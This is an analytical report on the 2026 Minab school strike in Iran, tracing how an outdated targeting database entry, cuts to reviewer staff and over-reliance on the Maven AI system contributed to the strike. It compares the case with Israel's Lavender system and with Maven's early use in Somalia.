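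The study offers a plan and a few examples from allies, but no Australian trial. West and colleagues accept that some missions will allow less freedom to make changes than others, but they warn against saving the practice for a major war, when the force would be learning it for the first time. Exercises could provide some of the missing pressure if the opposing side could also change its jamming and camouflage each night.

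## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site, which included the school, but more than six years later the note had still not reached the people planning strikes on Iran. The Pentagon has investigated but does not appear to have published its findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They broadly agree that US databases still listed the school as a military site, but they disagree about AI's part in the error.

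### What is established about the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The first air strikes of the war began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. Staff had already started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

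The missiles landed where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided. A Reuters investigation, reported in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres and identified at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting buildings near the school.

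President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, conceded in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US government has not publicly gone further. Airwars (2026) notes that when reporters documented damage to 39 Iranian schools and health facilities, Cooper denied that an American weapon was involved in 38 of them, all except Minab.

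The casualty figures vary with the source and the date.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian education ministry, 1 March | No total | 149 students |
| Iranian state media, early reports | 168 | No figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a six-month-old fetus | 120 students |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123, none older than 13 |

Airwars' figure is the best supported because its researchers identified each person by name. Some later articles give totals of 170 or more, which probably come from the early reports. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students, although many articles say the strike hit a girls' school.

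### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. Defense One (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, it was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that new walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the failure in September 2026, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's review, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it.

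Central Command officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, Futurism reported, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a later Los Angeles Times report on why the data had stayed out of date. The main targeting database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a tool that was not connected to this database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its database entry.

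Officials also blame the satellite imagery, which was seven years old according to The New York Times. Its age doesn't fully explain the error, because the playground markings were visible from space in 2018, so imagery from about 2019 should have shown the school. Either the planners used older or poorer images, or someone mistook the school in the images for a barracks because the database listed it as one.

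The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports a UN fact-finding mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit easily with the account of a forgotten database entry, but they could both be true, because a recent tip about a commander would have seemed more credible at a place already listed as a base. If there was such a tip, though, somebody had been paying attention to the compound shortly before the strike, which makes the failure to check it harder to excuse.

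### Who could have questioned the frame

In the data-frame model, a person questions her explanation when she meets something it cannot account for. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the anomaly, a change to the site, did so in 2019 and was not planning a strike. The planners in 2026 believed the site was an IRGC facility, as their records indicated. The crew of the *Vincennes* let their expectations override correct data on their consoles, whereas the Minab planners' main record was wrong.

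Several people could still have caught the error. The table combines reports by Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times, CNN and the news site Semafor, nearly all based on unnamed sources.

| Who | What could have contradicted the label | Time available | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysts | New walls, entrances and playground markings | Years | One recorded changes, but in an unconnected tool |
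| Staff reviewing the database entry | The analyst's note, the school's website | Years | They reviewed the site but did not update the entry |
| Reviewers just before the strike | A comparison of new and old images | 24 to 48 hours | Unclear whether anyone made it |
| Central Command's civilian-harm staff | Public maps and listings | Unclear | They did not review the site |
| Senior commanders | Warnings that some target intelligence was out of date | Unclear | They went ahead for "expediency" |

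In a minute or two, a reviewer could have found strong reason to stop by checking an online map or searching for the town's schools. But a person makes that search only if she already doubts the label or has instructions to check every label. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

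An organisation can deal with this by giving someone the job of raising doubts. The Pentagon had specialists in reducing civilian harm, but according to Torpey their number had fallen by roughly 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

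The last row of the table matters most for judging the commanders. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, ignoring the warnings led directly to the strike. A general warning that some entries were old would have given a commander reason to check the list for mistakes of this kind before using it, even though it would not have identified this entry as a school.

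### Review time as targets multiply

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to an Airwars analysis cited by Newswav, the United States and Israel reported striking more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State reported in its first six months. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

If *R* reviewers each have *H* hours to check *N* targets, each target gets *RH*/*N* hours. If each reviewer works two 12-hour shifts in the 48 hours before a strike, *H* is 24.

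| Targets | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 3,000 | 5 minutes | 29 seconds |

The columns match the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team before and after the cuts. The real time per target was presumably longer, because lawyers and intelligence staff also review targets, but nobody has published a figure. A reviewer might find a school on a map in 86 seconds, but could not compare images from different years, ask another agency about a discrepancy and wait for the answer in that time.

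However, haste on the day is a weaker explanation for Minab than for a strike on a moving missile launcher, because the school was a fixed site that had been visible for about nine years. One person working 1,800 hours a year could check 1,000 fixed targets each year before a war, spending nearly two hours on each. The full list is presumably longer, and people with the right skills are scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

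### Two accounts of AI's part

Within days of the strike, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which summarised documents for users.

In March, former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti that people were to blame. They said a known compound like this one would have been on a list that staff had compiled over many years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because software could have compared the images or found the school online. According to Gizmodo, officials told The New York Times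 that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, although investigators were still looking into it.

By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were describing an over-reliance on Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidate targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

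The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they explain different failures. Semafor's sources explained where the wrong label came from, and on the available evidence, people added it and failed to remove it. Bloomberg's sources explained why nobody caught it. If they are right, some staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. This is a form of automation bias, which can happen even when software works as designed. Maven's recommendation may also have made an old entry look recently checked, although it added no new evidence about the building.

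Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point because its sources worked on the review, while Semafor's were partly describing how such targets are usually handled. But both sets of sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to shift the blame. Officials who blame the software draw attention away from the commanders who reportedly ignored warnings, and Palantir has an interest in clearing it.

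Maven's ability to recognise objects is largely irrelevant to the Minab strike. Air Force Times repeats old accuracy figures in an article that discusses the strike, but those figures measure how well Maven finds objects in images, and nobody has reported that it misread an image of the school. Similar errors also happened before Maven existed. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

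### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known account of rushed target review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system anonymously. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. A sample check had already found the system wrong in about 10% of cases.

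One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that someone is male would catch few of these mistakes, because it does not test whether he is a militant. Similarly, a reviewer at Central Command who confirmed that the coordinates matched the database would have missed the error, because the coordinates were right for the building but the description was wrong.

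The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the legal definitions. This describes the rules rather than the practice the officers recounted, so it does not settle how long a review took. In experiments by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on AI than on human intelligence. This gives some reason to doubt that the officers' experience was typical, although the participants were not working through a wartime list.

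The two cases differ in where the mistake began. According to the officers, Lavender itself generated the suspicion by rating people's data, and commanders knew and accepted its approximate error rate. At Minab, the suspicion came from an old human judgement that passed through the software unchanged. No one has reported that Central Command knew what share of its entries were out of date. If it did not know, that was a separate failing, because it could have found out by checking a random sample of a few hundred.

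### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. An officer from outside Central Command began an independent investigation in March and submitted findings in April. Officials then wanted to examine the targeting process further because the mistakes went back years.

Congress has pressed for the results. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked about AI's role in the strike. In June, senators tried to withhold travel money from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until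 After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it in the month since.

By contrast, the Pentagon published Fogarty's findings on the *Vincennes* less than two months after the shootdown. Secrecy about Minab may also have slowed learning inside the military. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. CNN also cited a source who said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted Trump's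 claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding of recklessness depends on what commanders knew about the risk, so the warnings CNN reported could be crucial evidence. The Pentagon's report is the most likely place to find them.

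### More AI checking as a remedy

Without waiting for publication, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Some users reportedly thought in February that it already had a check of this kind. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies. Planners also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

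The main argument for the remedy is that software can check every target, leaving people to spend their time on the doubtful ones. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets includes ten with a civilian building that the database has missed. The software flags eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. A single reviewer with 24 working hours can then give each of the 58 flagged cases about 25 minutes, enough to compare images and make phone calls. If she had to check the whole list, she would have 86 seconds per target. In this example the software would probably save many lives.

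If reviewers treat an unflagged target as cleared, the two cases the software missed will get no attention, whereas previously they got 86 seconds. Users who trusted Maven to catch old records when it had no such function will probably trust it more now that it does. Shanahan warned in March of "short-circuiting critical human review". Central Command could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of unflagged targets, which would also show how many errors the software misses. It could insert known errors into exercises for the same purpose.

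The check also depends on evidence from outside the database. Software that compares an old entry with an old image from the same files will find that they agree. Public maps and websites are more independent and would have exposed the error at Minab, but an enemy who knows about the check could put a false school on a map to protect a base. Some real schools, especially in poor or rural areas, have no website. A flag should therefore prompt a closer look but not settle the matter, and the absence of a flag should count as only weak evidence that the entry is correct.

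Even with the changes, Maven cannot correct the military's main databases, so someone still has to enter what it finds. Otherwise a warning may stay in one system while the wrong entry remains in another, as happened with the analyst's note. The new arrangement is better in one respect, because the people planning the strikes use Maven and will see the warning, but other commands that take the same entry from the database may not.

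### Airwars' study of early Maven use in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, tests the argument, often made by supporters of AI targeting, that AI will spare civilians by making strikes more precise. It compares civilian harm before and after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software to an air base in Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. It reports that harm increased after that date and that there is no evidence the AI reduced it.

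The second conclusion is better supported than what the first one implies. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. In a hypothetical case where 40 strikes killed eight civilians before Maven arrived and 60 strikes killed 15 afterwards, those totals would not show whether the strikes that used Maven were deadlier than those that did not.

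| | Strikes with Maven | Strikes without Maven |
|---|---|---|
| If Maven made strikes safer | 2 deaths in 20 | 13 deaths in 40 |
| If Maven made strikes more dangerous | 12 deaths in 20 | 3 deaths in 40 |

Both rows add up to 15 deaths in 60 strikes, so the total cannot show which is true. Other things also changed at about the same time, including the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which the Trump administration loosened in March 2017. That could have raised civilian deaths whatever software the analysts used. The study therefore counts against confident claims that Maven protected civilians there, but it does not show that Maven endangered them.

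Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor named Barakat, the people inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of his friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person had to judge who was in it. When software detects more objects, commanders have to make more of these judgements, often in seconds.

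Researchers cannot tell from one case how often this happens. They would need a record of which strikes used AI, what it contributed and who died. Newswav reports that the United States may not be recording its use of AI in individual strikes, in which case even the Pentagon could not tell.
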